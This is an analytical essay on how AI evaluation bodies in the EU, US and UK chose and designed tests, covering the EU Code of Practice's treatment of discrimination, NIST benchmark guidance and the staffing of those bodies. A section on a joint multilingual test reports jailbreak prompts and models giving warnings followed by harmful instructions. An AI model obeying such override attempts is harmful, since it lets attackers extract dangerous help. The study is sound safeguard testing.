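| Digital Services Act | Assessment of risks to fundamental rights | It covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Digital Markets Act | Rules for designated "gatekeeper" companies | It requires no assessment of fundamental rights |

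CDT shows convincingly that none of these laws requires the provider of an advanced model to test it for discrimination. But the experts left out the most directly relevant laws, the EU's equality directives, which prohibit employers from discriminating, whatever software they use. The directives give an applicant a claim against an employer, but they share the weakness of the British approach, because the claim usually comes after a harm that the applicant may never discover.

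Testing finished systems also makes scientific sense because an LLM's bias can depend on the task. A model may treat two candidates equally when asked to suggest a salary but unequally when asked to write a reference. No provider can predict every use of its model, and a good score on a general bias test could give an employer false confidence. In the second draft, the experts had likewise considered whether providers could meaningfully assess a risk at the level of the model.

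The civil society groups replied that some of these problems come from how the provider trained and adjusted the model. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards without certifying each car model. The comparison is partly fair, because if a thousand products use the same biased model, it takes far less work for its provider to find the fault once than for a thousand smaller companies to look for it. But bias depends on the use more than an engine's safety depends on the car, so a test of the model could supplement a test of the product but not replace it.

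A more practical motive was to get companies to sign. The joint letter quotes the chairs as saying they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The groups reviewed the frameworks the chairs had cited and judged that all but one failed to address human rights meaningfully.

This seems to be one way the catastrophic-risk tradition shaped the Code. AI companies had written their frameworks mainly around weapons, hacking and autonomy, and guidance modelled on those frameworks would tend to leave out the same risks. The chairs' aim was reasonable, since a voluntary code achieves little if few companies sign it. That aim explains why the compulsory list is short, but it does not help to interpret the law.

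### Model rules before product rules

The provider duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Most of the rules for high-risk systems had also been due to start in August 2026, which would have suited the experts' argument. Makers of recruitment software would have had to start checking their data for bias at the same time as the Commission gained the power to enforce the obligations the Code covers against model providers.

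The EU then passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect in July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those used in recruitment, and the later date applies to AI built into regulated products.

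For 16 months, therefore, the Commission can act against a provider that neglects the risks of weapons or loss of control, but the Act's main protection against biased hiring software does not yet apply, although data protection and equality law do. The delay makes the experts' claim that other laws would cover discrimination less true until the end of 2027. It isn't evidence that they argued in bad faith, because they could not have known about it when they wrote the third draft in March 2025.

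The delay could have lasting effects, because providers that must now test for four risks will hire people and build tools for those four. By the time the makers of high-risk systems must look for bias, testing for catastrophic risk will probably have a considerable head start in Europe. These makers will also have less information than they need, because a provider that never tested its model for discrimination has no results to give them.

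The same amending law does strengthen protection against some social harms, prohibiting AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. Both were among the risks that the experts had made optional in the third draft, and legislators banned the practices instead of asking providers to assess the risk. A ban works less well for discrimination, which is already illegal in many settings but difficult to find, because finding it requires testing.

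The AI Office could encourage such tests without a new law. Signatories must consider relevant information from the Office when they list risks, so it could send them evidence that advanced models discriminate in ways that weaker ones don't. It could also issue guidelines on what systemic risk means, as its note in the second draft suggested. These would set out its interpretation for Meta as well as for the signatories. The chairs also want the Commission to clarify the definition, but in a way that would make it harder to require tests for discrimination.

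## Common guidance on measurement and joint international tests

The dispute over the EU Code was mainly about which risks developers should test for. Governments have found it easier to agree on how to test. The US and UK institutes, the EU AI Office and bodies from seven other countries belong to an international network that runs joint tests and publishes advice on testing methods. Much of that advice builds on a document the US institute drafted in January 2026.

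### The US institute's draft on benchmarks

NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers benchmarks that software can run and score. NIST wrote it for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guidance is voluntary and draws on NIST's own evaluations of frontier models.

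Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, describes the main recommendations, which come to five steps:

1. State the objective, including how someone will use the results.
2. Name the construct.
3. Choose a benchmark, and record whether it measures the construct directly or only through a proxy.
4. Design the protocol, meaning the prompts, the settings and whether the model can search the internet, so that the results allow a fair comparison and reflect real use.
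5. Report the uncertainty, and claim no more than the benchmark supports.

An evaluator also has to decide whether to use a benchmark. Benchmarks work best for structured tasks with verifiable answers that stay the same over time, and less well for subjective questions, changing conditions and tasks that involve people.

Evaluators often ignore this advice. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, three members of the institute's staff, criticizes many evaluations for not stating precisely what they measured. For example, a developer may report accuracy on a set of mathematics problems as if it measured mathematical reasoning in general.

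NIST still presented AI 800-2 as a draft in June 2026, and the international network linked to that draft in July. It is unclear whether NIST has finalised it since.

### The same steps for a bias test and a chemistry test

The National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights group, tried out the draft on a test for bias. The group asked several LLMs to recommend houses to potential buyers and looked for racial steering, which means directing people to different areas based on their race. The table applies the five steps to a simplified test of this kind and to an imagined test of chemistry knowledge.

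| Step | Housing recommendations | Chemistry knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Decide whether an estate agent should use the model | Decide whether the model needs closer testing for weapons risks |
| Construct | Racial steering | Knowledge of advanced chemistry |
| Benchmark | Pairs of requests that differ only in the buyer's name, a proxy for race | Exam questions, which measure knowledge directly but are only a proxy for help with a weapon |
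| Protocol | Requests like those that real buyers write | Prompts that bring out the model's best performance, with no internet access |
| Uncertainty | An interval around the gap between groups | An interval around the share of correct answers |
| Unsuitable for finding out | Where buyers end up living | Whether a novice could do the laboratory work |

The arithmetic is also similar. Suppose the housing test has 500 pairs. In 60 of them the model suggests a wealthier area to the buyer with the White-sounding name, in 40 it does the opposite, and in 400 it treats both alike. Suppose the model also answers 140 of 200 chemistry questions correctly. The estimates, with 95% confidence intervals, are:

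- Steering gap: (60 − 40) / 500 = 4 percentage points, with a standard error of √((0.2 − 0.04²) / 500) ≈ 2 points and an interval from about 0.1 to 7.9 points.
- Chemistry accuracy: 140 / 200 = 70%, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 3.2 points and an interval from about 64% to 76%.

The housing tester should therefore report some evidence of steering that could be trivial or fairly serious. The chemistry result measures knowledge, not uplift.

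The two tests differ most in their protocols. A chemistry tester who wants to know the worst a skilled user could achieve has good reason to keep improving the prompts. A housing tester who did the same might find a prompt that makes the model blatantly racist but that no buyer would write. That result would be useful for red teaming but would give a misleading estimate of what ordinary customers experience.

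### Two meanings of accuracy

On 19 February 2026 NIST published a report on statistical validity, NIST AI 800-3. The institute wrote it with the Information Technology Laboratory, which had been responsible for the Generative AI Profile. NIST's *New Report* explains that one accuracy figure can answer either of two questions. If pᵢ is the probability that a model answers question i correctly, then:

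- Benchmark accuracy is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n, the model's expected score on these n questions.
- Generalized accuracy is the average of p over the wider population of similar questions.

If the model in the chemistry example got the same 140 questions right every time, its benchmark accuracy would be 70% with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy would still have an interval from 64% to 76%, because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark but not on the wider population of questions.

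This distinction matters for bias tests too. An estate agent wants to know how the model treats future customers, and most of their names won't be on the tester's list. A larger sample of names would help, but Tonneau and colleagues found that cues other than names can produce different biases for the same group.

The report also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, a technique closely related to the one CAISI later used to compare DeepSeek with American models. NIST applied them to 22 LLMs on three benchmarks. The chemistry questions in one benchmark, the science test GPQA-Diamond, were particularly difficult for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions were hard for the models, so a tester can't safely assume that a model that fails "easy" chemistry questions will also fail the hard ones.

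The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. In NIST's example, a set of LLMs averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks but answered individual questions more consistently on one of them. A housing tester could use this to learn whether a model steers buyers consistently in a few situations or inconsistently in many, which would probably require different remedies from the developer.

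### TEVV-Athlon and effects on people

NIST's August 2026 draft, NIST AI 200-2, is about designing assessments that might trace a recommendation through to its effect on someone's life, which a benchmark can't do. The "TEVV" in the framework's name stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework covers older machine-learning systems as well as LLMs and agents, so an employer could apply it to recruitment software that has no chatbot.

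Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages. In plain terms, they amount roughly to this:

1. **Articulate and organize:** work out what the organisation needs to know.
2. **Define and construct:** turn those needs into things to measure and ways to measure them.
3. **Apply and measure:** run the assessment.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate:** combine the results and question what they mean.

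The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For example, a benefits office might combine a benchmark on the benefit rules with a field test involving claimants to find out whether a chatbot knows the rules and whether people can use its answers. ARIA's CoRIx score also combines several kinds of evidence.

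The framework is meant to cover effects on people. NIST describes it as a way to assess "real-world impact and outcomes", and to show that a system meets an organisation's goals while keeping negative impacts low. But NIST's announcement doesn't name any particular impact, such as discrimination. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents the main advantage as letting organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. An organisation could therefore test thoroughly for unequal treatment, or it could complete all four stages without considering the subject and measure only whether its staff save time.

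### The network's first joint test

Institutes can also get different results from similar methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024, began by addressing this problem. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In a pilot that autumn, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's first score was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The teams compared code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted answers and how much text it allowed the model to write. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%.

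Debugging couldn't remove the differences between three teams' scores on a reading test. The US team's score was 82.7, Singapore's was 77.5 and the UK's was 73.3. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the US team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving its instructions. All three scores could be correct, because the US team was measuring something closer to the model's best performance.

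The 9.4-point difference between the US and UK scores is larger than the 7.6-point gap CAISI later reported between GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 on a science benchmark. CAISI tested both models itself, so its comparison doesn't have this problem. But if two governments each tested their own country's models and compared scores, they could easily conclude that one model was better when it had only been given a better prompt.

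The members used the pilot to practise working together, not to measure danger. They knew that models already scored near the maximum on at least two of the three benchmarks.

### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which did concern harm. The network presented it in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of whether the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, worked as well in other languages as in English. The ten languages included Mandarin Chinese and French, which have plenty of training text, and Telugu and Kiswahili, which have less.

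The researchers started with 699 prompts in English and newly translated more than 6,000 for the exercise:

| Harm category | Prompts in English | What the model should avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 251 | Obeying attempts to override its instructions |
| Privacy | 148 | Helping to disclose private information |
| Intellectual property | 100 | Encouraging plagiarism and similar violations |
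| Violent crime | 100 | Enabling or encouraging violence |
| Non-violent crime | 100 | Helping with offences such as tax evasion |

A third LLM judged whether each answer was acceptable. People who knew the language then checked its judgments, and their decisions determined the published scores.

Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, even in Mandarin Chinese and Japanese, though all languages stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking and strongest for intellectual property. In five languages, including Malay and Telugu, models sometimes gave a warning and then some harmful instructions. Such mixed answers are hard for an automated judge to assess, and Vij and colleagues concluded that people still need to check its assessments.

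Refusals were also harder to grade in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, because models tended to avoid refusing bluntly in those languages. The researchers attributed this to politeness in those cultures. A judge that looked for an explicit "no" could miss a polite refusal.

These results are only indicative. The researchers used a single run for each language and few annotators, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw a prompt again. Some translations kept English names or foreign cultural references, so a weaker score in Telugu could come partly from a clumsily translated prompt.

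The exercise's five categories did not include discrimination or chemical or biological weapons. It could still reveal unequal treatment by language, as could CAISI's test for Chinese state narratives. For example, a model that protects privacy less well in Kiswahili treats Kiswahili speakers worse.

### Agents, and the EU AI Office's part

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. One strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other covered cybersecurity. The UK, Singapore and Japan again led the exercise, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), a web page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

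*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* describes how the participants used lessons from the language test. They translated English tasks into eight other languages, added a second LLM as judge and asked annotators for more detailed observations. They also translated the instructions for the agents and the judges to see whether this changed the results. France and South Korea ran their own variations.

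The EU AI Office took part in the language test and was one of the three members that ran the cybersecurity tests on agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The Commission's main conclusion was that small changes in an evaluation's design can greatly affect the results. This was useful practice for the Office, which can evaluate models itself under the AI Act and may have to defend its findings against a company that got a different score.

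The United States is not listed as a participant in either the language or the agent exercise, and the reason is unclear. The network presented the language test only three weeks after President Trump's inauguration, so work on it probably began before he took office. The change of government therefore isn't an obvious explanation for the US absence from that test.

### A new name and common advice

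The network later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Judging by official texts, the name changed between 17 July 2025, when the Commission still used the old one, and January 2026, when the papers on the joint tests used the new one. The original paper on the language test, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025), uses the old name. The Australian government's page on the same test, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), is dated February 2025 but was updated in June 2026 and now uses the new name.

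CAISI hosted network members in San Diego in December 2025, and the network published areas of consensus on automated tests in February 2026. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Those aims are much more political than the advice, which covers prompts, scoring and error bars.

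The full guidance followed on 24 July 2026, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on AI 800-2 and is for independent evaluators who use existing tests. It recommends that they define the construct before testing, explain why the tasks represent it and check automated marking against human judgments. It also recommends that they adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another, because the prompts may otherwise work only on that test.

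The network points out that the EU's Code of Practice also requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result comes from what the evaluator meant to test, not from a flaw in the setup. External validity means that the result holds outside the test. The network's advice is voluntary, but following it should make it easier for evaluators to meet the Code's requirements.

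### Does a shared method amount to agreement?

Shared methods have solved some problems. Without them, the three institutes in the pilot could have argued for months about a mathematics score that was caused by a limit on answer length. Ten governments with different laws and politics can now check one another's work, at least in principle.

Evaluation bodies can follow common guidance on measurement without agreeing on what to test. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which responds to AI 800-2, says the most consequential decisions come at the start of an evaluation, in choosing what to measure and why. It warns that a well-executed evaluation can still miss the harms that matter most. The alliance and the 17 other groups that signed the letter wanted NIST to recommend tests for two kinds of discrimination: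 different outputs for otherwise identical people, and worse outcomes for a protected group.

They also wanted human review, red teaming and field testing alongside benchmarks. When the alliance ran its own test, manual checks found invented content and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who study the reliability of agents, raises a related concern about the gap between benchmark scores and real-world results.

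One reply to the civil rights groups is that general guidance on benchmarks shouldn't favour any subject. Chemistry testers don't need advice on housing law, and AI 800-2 works for a housing test, since the alliance used it for one. This is a fair defence of the method, but it leaves the groups' main criticism unanswered, because an organisation can follow the guidance fully while testing only for weapons knowledge or only for discrimination.

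The network's guidance is not fully neutral between tests for social harm and tests for catastrophic risk. It mainly covers capability evaluations, such as tests of chemistry knowledge, and leaves out "propensity" evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as racial steering. It mentions hiring software only to say that a business may prefer to avoid missing strong candidates or to filter out weak ones. It also leaves out human uplift studies, which provide some of the best evidence on catastrophic risk. The network says it started with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run those first, and that it may cover other types later. The US institute has since drafted separate guidance on uplift, SP 2400-801.

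Automation could narrow the choice of subjects further. The network warns that evaluators who automate their marking may drift towards constructs that a machine can easily score. It doesn't apply this warning to social harm, but the warning fairly clearly extends to it. Software can mark a chemistry answer or count which neighbourhoods a model recommends, but it would struggle to judge whether a recommendation humiliated someone.

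A more favourable interpretation is that the technical language allowed some work to continue when "fairness" and "safety" had become politically awkward. This is an inference, since none of these documents makes that argument. The best evidence for it is the article by Keller and colleagues, which presents construct validity, post-release effects and public consultation as ways to speed up American innovation. Harm-centred researchers have wanted all three for years. The article doesn't mention discrimination, but a researcher could use its programme to justify studying it.

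The network's history also fits this interpretation. The US was absent from two joint tests, then hosted a meeting and helped write common advice by the time the network had dropped "safety" from its name. The timing doesn't prove that the new name kept the US involved, because NIST has always been a measurement agency and the pilot had given every member a practical reason to focus on method.

One proposal in the coalition's letter was to count discriminatory outputs as a form of worst-case behaviour that evaluators must assess in fields such as housing and employment. NIST can't require this through voluntary guidance, but it could add discrimination as an example in the final version without changing any step of the method.

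## Whom the evaluation bodies hired

Even with guidance on method, an evaluation body's staff must decide what to test, and they can run only the tests they know how to design. NIST assigned its ARIA program to researchers who study language, psychology and how people use computers. The US and UK institutes put AI researchers, several of them from AI companies, in charge of their early testing. The EU AI Office also needed lawyers because it enforces the AI Act.

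The table covers senior people and a few researchers named in official announcements, author lists or press reports. The last column gives an earlier employer or, for people who kept another job, their main employer. The table leaves out nearly all the ordinary staff who write and run the tests. NIST's page for one of them, *Jodi Casabianca (Fed)* (2026), gives her job title and team but no discipline or previous job. The table also doesn't cover anyone's opinions, which can't be inferred from a former employer.

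| Body | Person and role | Discipline | Earlier or main employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, ARIA | Reva Schwartz, programme lead | Linguistics and phonetics | US Secret Service |
| NIST, ARIA | Rumman Chowdhury, associate | Data science and social science | Humane Intelligence |
| US institute | Elizabeth Kelly, first director | Law and economic policy | White House |
| US institute | Paul Christiano, head of AI safety | Computer science | Alignment Research Center; OpenAI |
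| US institute | Adam Russell, chief vision officer | Social anthropology | University of Southern California; US defence and intelligence research agencies |
| US institute | Rob Reich, senior adviser | Political science and philosophy | Stanford University |
| US institute | Mark Latonero, head of international engagement | Social effects of technology | White House |
| US institute | Collin Burns, chosen as director in 2026 | AI research | Anthropic; OpenAI |
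| US institute | Chris Fall, director in 2026 | Research management | MITRE; Energy Department |
| US institute | Arvind Raman, acting director from July 2026 | Engineering | Purdue University |
| UK institute | Yarin Gal, research director | Machine learning | University of Oxford |
| UK institute | Geoffrey Irving, research director, later chief scientist | AI safety | Google DeepMind; OpenAI |
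| UK institute | Jade Leung, chief technology officer | AI governance | OpenAI |
| UK institute | Chris Summerfield, research director | Cognitive neuroscience | University of Oxford; Google DeepMind |
| EU Code | Nuria Oliver, co-chair, transparency and copyright | Computer science | ELLIS Alicante, a research foundation |
| EU Code | Alexander Peukert, co-chair, transparency and copyright | Law | Goethe University Frankfurt |
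| EU Code | Matthias Samwald, chair, risk assessment | AI research | Medical University of Vienna |
| EU Code | Yoshua Bengio, chair, technical risk mitigation | Machine learning | University of Montreal |
| EU Code | Marietje Schaake, chair, governance | Technology policy | Stanford University; European Parliament |

### The team behind ARIA

Schwartz had worked on social harm at NIST before ARIA began. She was the agency's principal investigator for AI bias and had helped with its AI Risk Management Framework, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. In the interview *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), she recalls her earlier job as a forensic scientist at the Secret Service and complains that organisations often treat technology as a cleaner and more objective solution than it is.

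NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* lists the disciplines of the programme's five leads. Two came from computer science, one with a specialism in how people come to trust a system. Another combined human-centred computing with psychology and neuroscience. The annotation lead came from "humanistic social science", and another lead specialised in psychometrics, the measurement of abilities and attitudes, which is useful for assessing construct validity. The listed disciplines did not include weapons or cybersecurity, although Patrick Hall, who worked on red teaming, could draw on outside testers.

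Schwartz and colleagues drafted the pilot plan in June 2024. Seven of the ten authors were staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The other three, Chowdhury, Hall and Gabriella Waters, were associates, who contribute to NIST's work without being its employees. Chowdhury also led Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that ran the October 2024 red-teaming exercise. ARIA therefore relied on the same small community to help design the programme and to carry out part of it.

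### Paul Christiano and the US institute's first leaders

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over a plan to appoint Christiano. They reportedly feared that the institute's objectivity could suffer because of his association with effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good, and with longtermism, which prioritizes the long-term future. One source claimed that the department had rushed him through the hiring process.

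The story relies on at least two unnamed people with "direct knowledge of the situation". VentureBeat did not say whether these sources worked at NIST or how many staff had made the threat. It asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment but had received no reply when it published. The reported objection was to Christiano's associations rather than to any test he had designed, so it is weak evidence of how he would do the job.

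Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists answered the objection by telling VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as President Biden's order had asked NIST and the institute to do. But he also understood why NIST scientists would be uneasy. They were used to measuring things that exist, and whoever got the job, the institute would have to evaluate hypothetical risks from general-purpose models.

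The evidence of a dispute over the institute's choice of outside researchers was firmer than the evidence of the threatened resignations, because the critics were named. In December 2023, members of the House science committee from both parties criticised NIST in a letter for not announcing a competitive process for research grants connected with the institute. According to VentureBeat, they were mainly concerned about a possible grant to RAND.

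Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment on 16 April 2024. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* gives the date, and the Commerce Department's release of the same title gives the official biographies. Christiano had led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he pioneered a method of training models on human judgments of their answers. He later launched a frontier-model testing initiative that became part of the evaluation organisation METR. Few people had comparable experience of the work the institute wanted to do.

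Christiano was the only AI researcher among the five people Raimondo named that day. Russell is an anthropologist, Reich has a doctorate in the philosophy of education, and Latonero had worked on NIST's risk framework, so the institute's leadership had plenty of social science expertise. But it was Christiano who would design and run tests "for capabilities of national security concern". Russell would shape the institute's vision, Reich would bring in the views of civil society groups, and Latonero would deal with other governments. The department gave none of them the job of designing tests for discrimination.

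Evaluators from other agencies also take part in the institute's tests through the TRAINS taskforce (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). A list of the institute's own staff would therefore understate its access to weapons specialists and leave out any social scientists those agencies lend.

### The UK institute's recruits

The British body began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Its first advisory board of AI researchers and security officials included Bengio, Christiano and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Christiano later joined the American government.

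Gal came from academic machine learning, and Irving and Leung from AI companies. Summerfield studies how people learn and make decisions, which makes him an obvious choice to lead research on social effects. He co-wrote the 2025 persuasion study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. That experiment needed both of the institute's main research communities because it involved training persuasive models and measuring changes in opinion.

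Later appointments also drew on people with security backgrounds. After the institute changed its name, Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became its interim director. The institute still recruited for social research, and in 2026 it advertised for a research engineer to join its Societal Impacts team. Its budget was several times that of the American institute, so it could afford teams to study both persuasion and hacking.

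### Lawyers, chairs and a scientific panel in the EU

The AI Office had about 140 employees in April 2025, including IT experts, lawyers, policy specialists, economists and administrative assistants, according to De La Feld's *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (2025). The article does not give the number in each profession. The total is also a poor measure of the Office's testing capacity, because the Office has other work, such as supporting AI research and innovation.

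The independent experts who wrote the Code of Practice worked in four groups under chairs and vice-chairs. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a vice-chair under Bengio, had helped set up the British institute while working as a government adviser. Alexander Zacherl and Marta Ziosi were the vice-chairs under Samwald, whose group was responsible for assessing risks. Zacherl had worked at the British institute, and Ziosi had co-written a study of bias in a predictive policing tool.

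Outside groups could comment on the drafts, but this did not guarantee them influence. Reporters Sans Frontières, the press freedom organisation, walked out on 2 April 2025. De La Feld quotes its objection to "the exorbitant weight of industry in the process". Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the draft had no concrete provision to protect access to reliable information. The walkout is evidence of how one group felt about the process, but it doesn't establish how much the companies changed the drafts.

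The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI providers. The Commission's rules allow up to 60 members. The panel can warn the AI Office about possible systemic risks and advise it on which models pose them. Its experts can raise concerns about discrimination with the Office even if a provider chose not to test for it.

### Job losses at NIST

In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs. Axios predicted that the cuts would gut NIST's US AI Safety Institute, which was only 15 months old. Probation typically covers the first year or two of employment, according to Kowatek's *US AI Safety Institute could face big cuts*. Fortune (2025) estimated that NIST could lose up to 500 of its roughly 3,400 employees, about 15%.

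The firings in early March were much smaller. NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 2% of its workforce, and 42 of them worked in the offices that handle semiconductor subsidies. According to unnamed sources in Axios (2025), none of the 73 were technical staff. If that is right, this round did not remove the scientists who tested models, and the February headlines greatly overstated the immediate threat to them.

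NIST also lost the head of its Computer Security Division, two of his group leaders and roughly ten other staff, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The losses therefore included people who worked on security, a subject the new administration favoured, as well as people who worked on bias.

### Where ARIA's founders went

By May 2025, Schwartz and Waters were at Civitaas Insights, which they had founded together. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), a paper that calls for a new way of evaluating AI's real-world effects, lists this affiliation. Several other people from ARIA also worked on the paper, including Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, Hall of George Washington University, Shomik Jain of MIT and Kyra Yee of the job site Indeed.

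NIST kept a good part of the ARIA team, since most of the people who wrote ARIA's 2026 manual had also worked on its 2024 design. Chowdhury, Hall and Waters had never been NIST employees, and of the seven staff authors in June 2024, only Schwartz and Yee appear in the paper with a new employer. Yee's move may have had nothing to do with the change of government, because Yee is not on the author list of the later version of the plan that NIST cites in its pilot report.

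NIST had scheduled ARIA's first full evaluation for spring 2025, according to the *ARIA Program Overview*. Schwartz, the programme's lead, had left by May, and the report NIST published that November covered only the pilot. Her departure may have contributed to the delay, but many other things could have too, and her reasons for leaving aren't on record.

Schwartz and Waters took the method with them to Civitaas, the company they founded. In *Contextual Awareness is All You Need*, Schwartz describes it as a "testing-as-a-service" business that started inside Humane Intelligence. In March 2026, in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, they criticised tests that centre on models and miss how behaviour varies between users and workplaces, and they proposed an alternative called FRAME. The same criticism had been the argument for ARIA. A private business can continue this kind of research, but its clients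 have less reason than a public agency to publish an embarrassing result.

### The search for an American director

Kelly left the US institute in February 2025. The Commerce Department's next widely reported choice came in April 2026, when it picked Burns. There are different accounts of what happened to him:

- Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department chose Fall while Burns was still completing the paperwork to start.
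- The Associated Press reported that the department hired Burns and fired him within days.
- MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

If the Post was right, the White House judged Burns by his former employer. A conflict-of-interest rule could reasonably keep him away from tests of Anthropic's models, but excluding him from the whole job is harder to justify, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to at the companies that build them.

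Fall had a more conventional government career. He had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research for the government. The Commerce Department told MeriTalk that he had the "scientific leadership" the institute needed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he resigned in July after three months.

According to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, Raman took over CAISI temporarily while continuing to run NIST, where he had been sworn in only on 30 June. His research subjects include human biomechanics and atomic force microscopy, which maps surfaces at a tiny scale (ANSI, 2026), so he is a measurement scientist rather than an AI specialist. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

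It is also unclear how much power the job carried. CNA reported in October 2026 that six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the institute. That would be around the time Burns and Fall were competing for the post. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

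### Did the staff choose the tests?

The order of events suggests that political instructions usually set the limits, while staff had a good deal of influence within them.

NIST is the best example of staff influencing an evaluation body's work. Schwartz, who led ARIA, was working on bias and the risk framework before the programme existed, and it reflected that work. But Congress had already asked for the framework in 2020, and NIST had tested technologies with human users for decades, so she didn't have to persuade the agency to take up either kind of work.

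Biden's order on weapons risks came six months before Christiano's appointment to the US institute, so Christiano can't have caused it. He and his colleagues may have influenced what the institute did next, since its mission still included "known impacts" but its first model tests did not cover discrimination. Showing that they did would require internal records of which tests they proposed and which ones their superiors turned down.

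The later evidence suggests that the institute's remit shaped its choice of tests more than its staff's backgrounds did. The institute kept testing security and evaluating foreign models through several changes of leadership, although Burns, Fall and Raman had very different careers. It also had staff who knew about testing for social harm. Stevie Bergman, who wrote the institute's article on measurement science with two others, had helped write the Weidinger survey that found so few tests of AI's effects on people. The institute still did not publish a test for discrimination.

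In Britain, Summerfield was already leading research on social impacts when the institute published its career-advice test, and he was still there when later tests no longer covered bias. A shortage of suitable staff is unlikely to explain that change. His expertise probably helps explain why persuasion and emotional reliance became such large subjects, because they suit a cognitive scientist and ministers had not ruled them out.

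The EU comes closest to a controlled comparison. The same chairs oversaw the December 2024 draft, which made large-scale discrimination a compulsory subject, and the March 2025 draft, which made it optional. The chairs' disciplines and former employers were the same for both drafts, so they can't explain the change.
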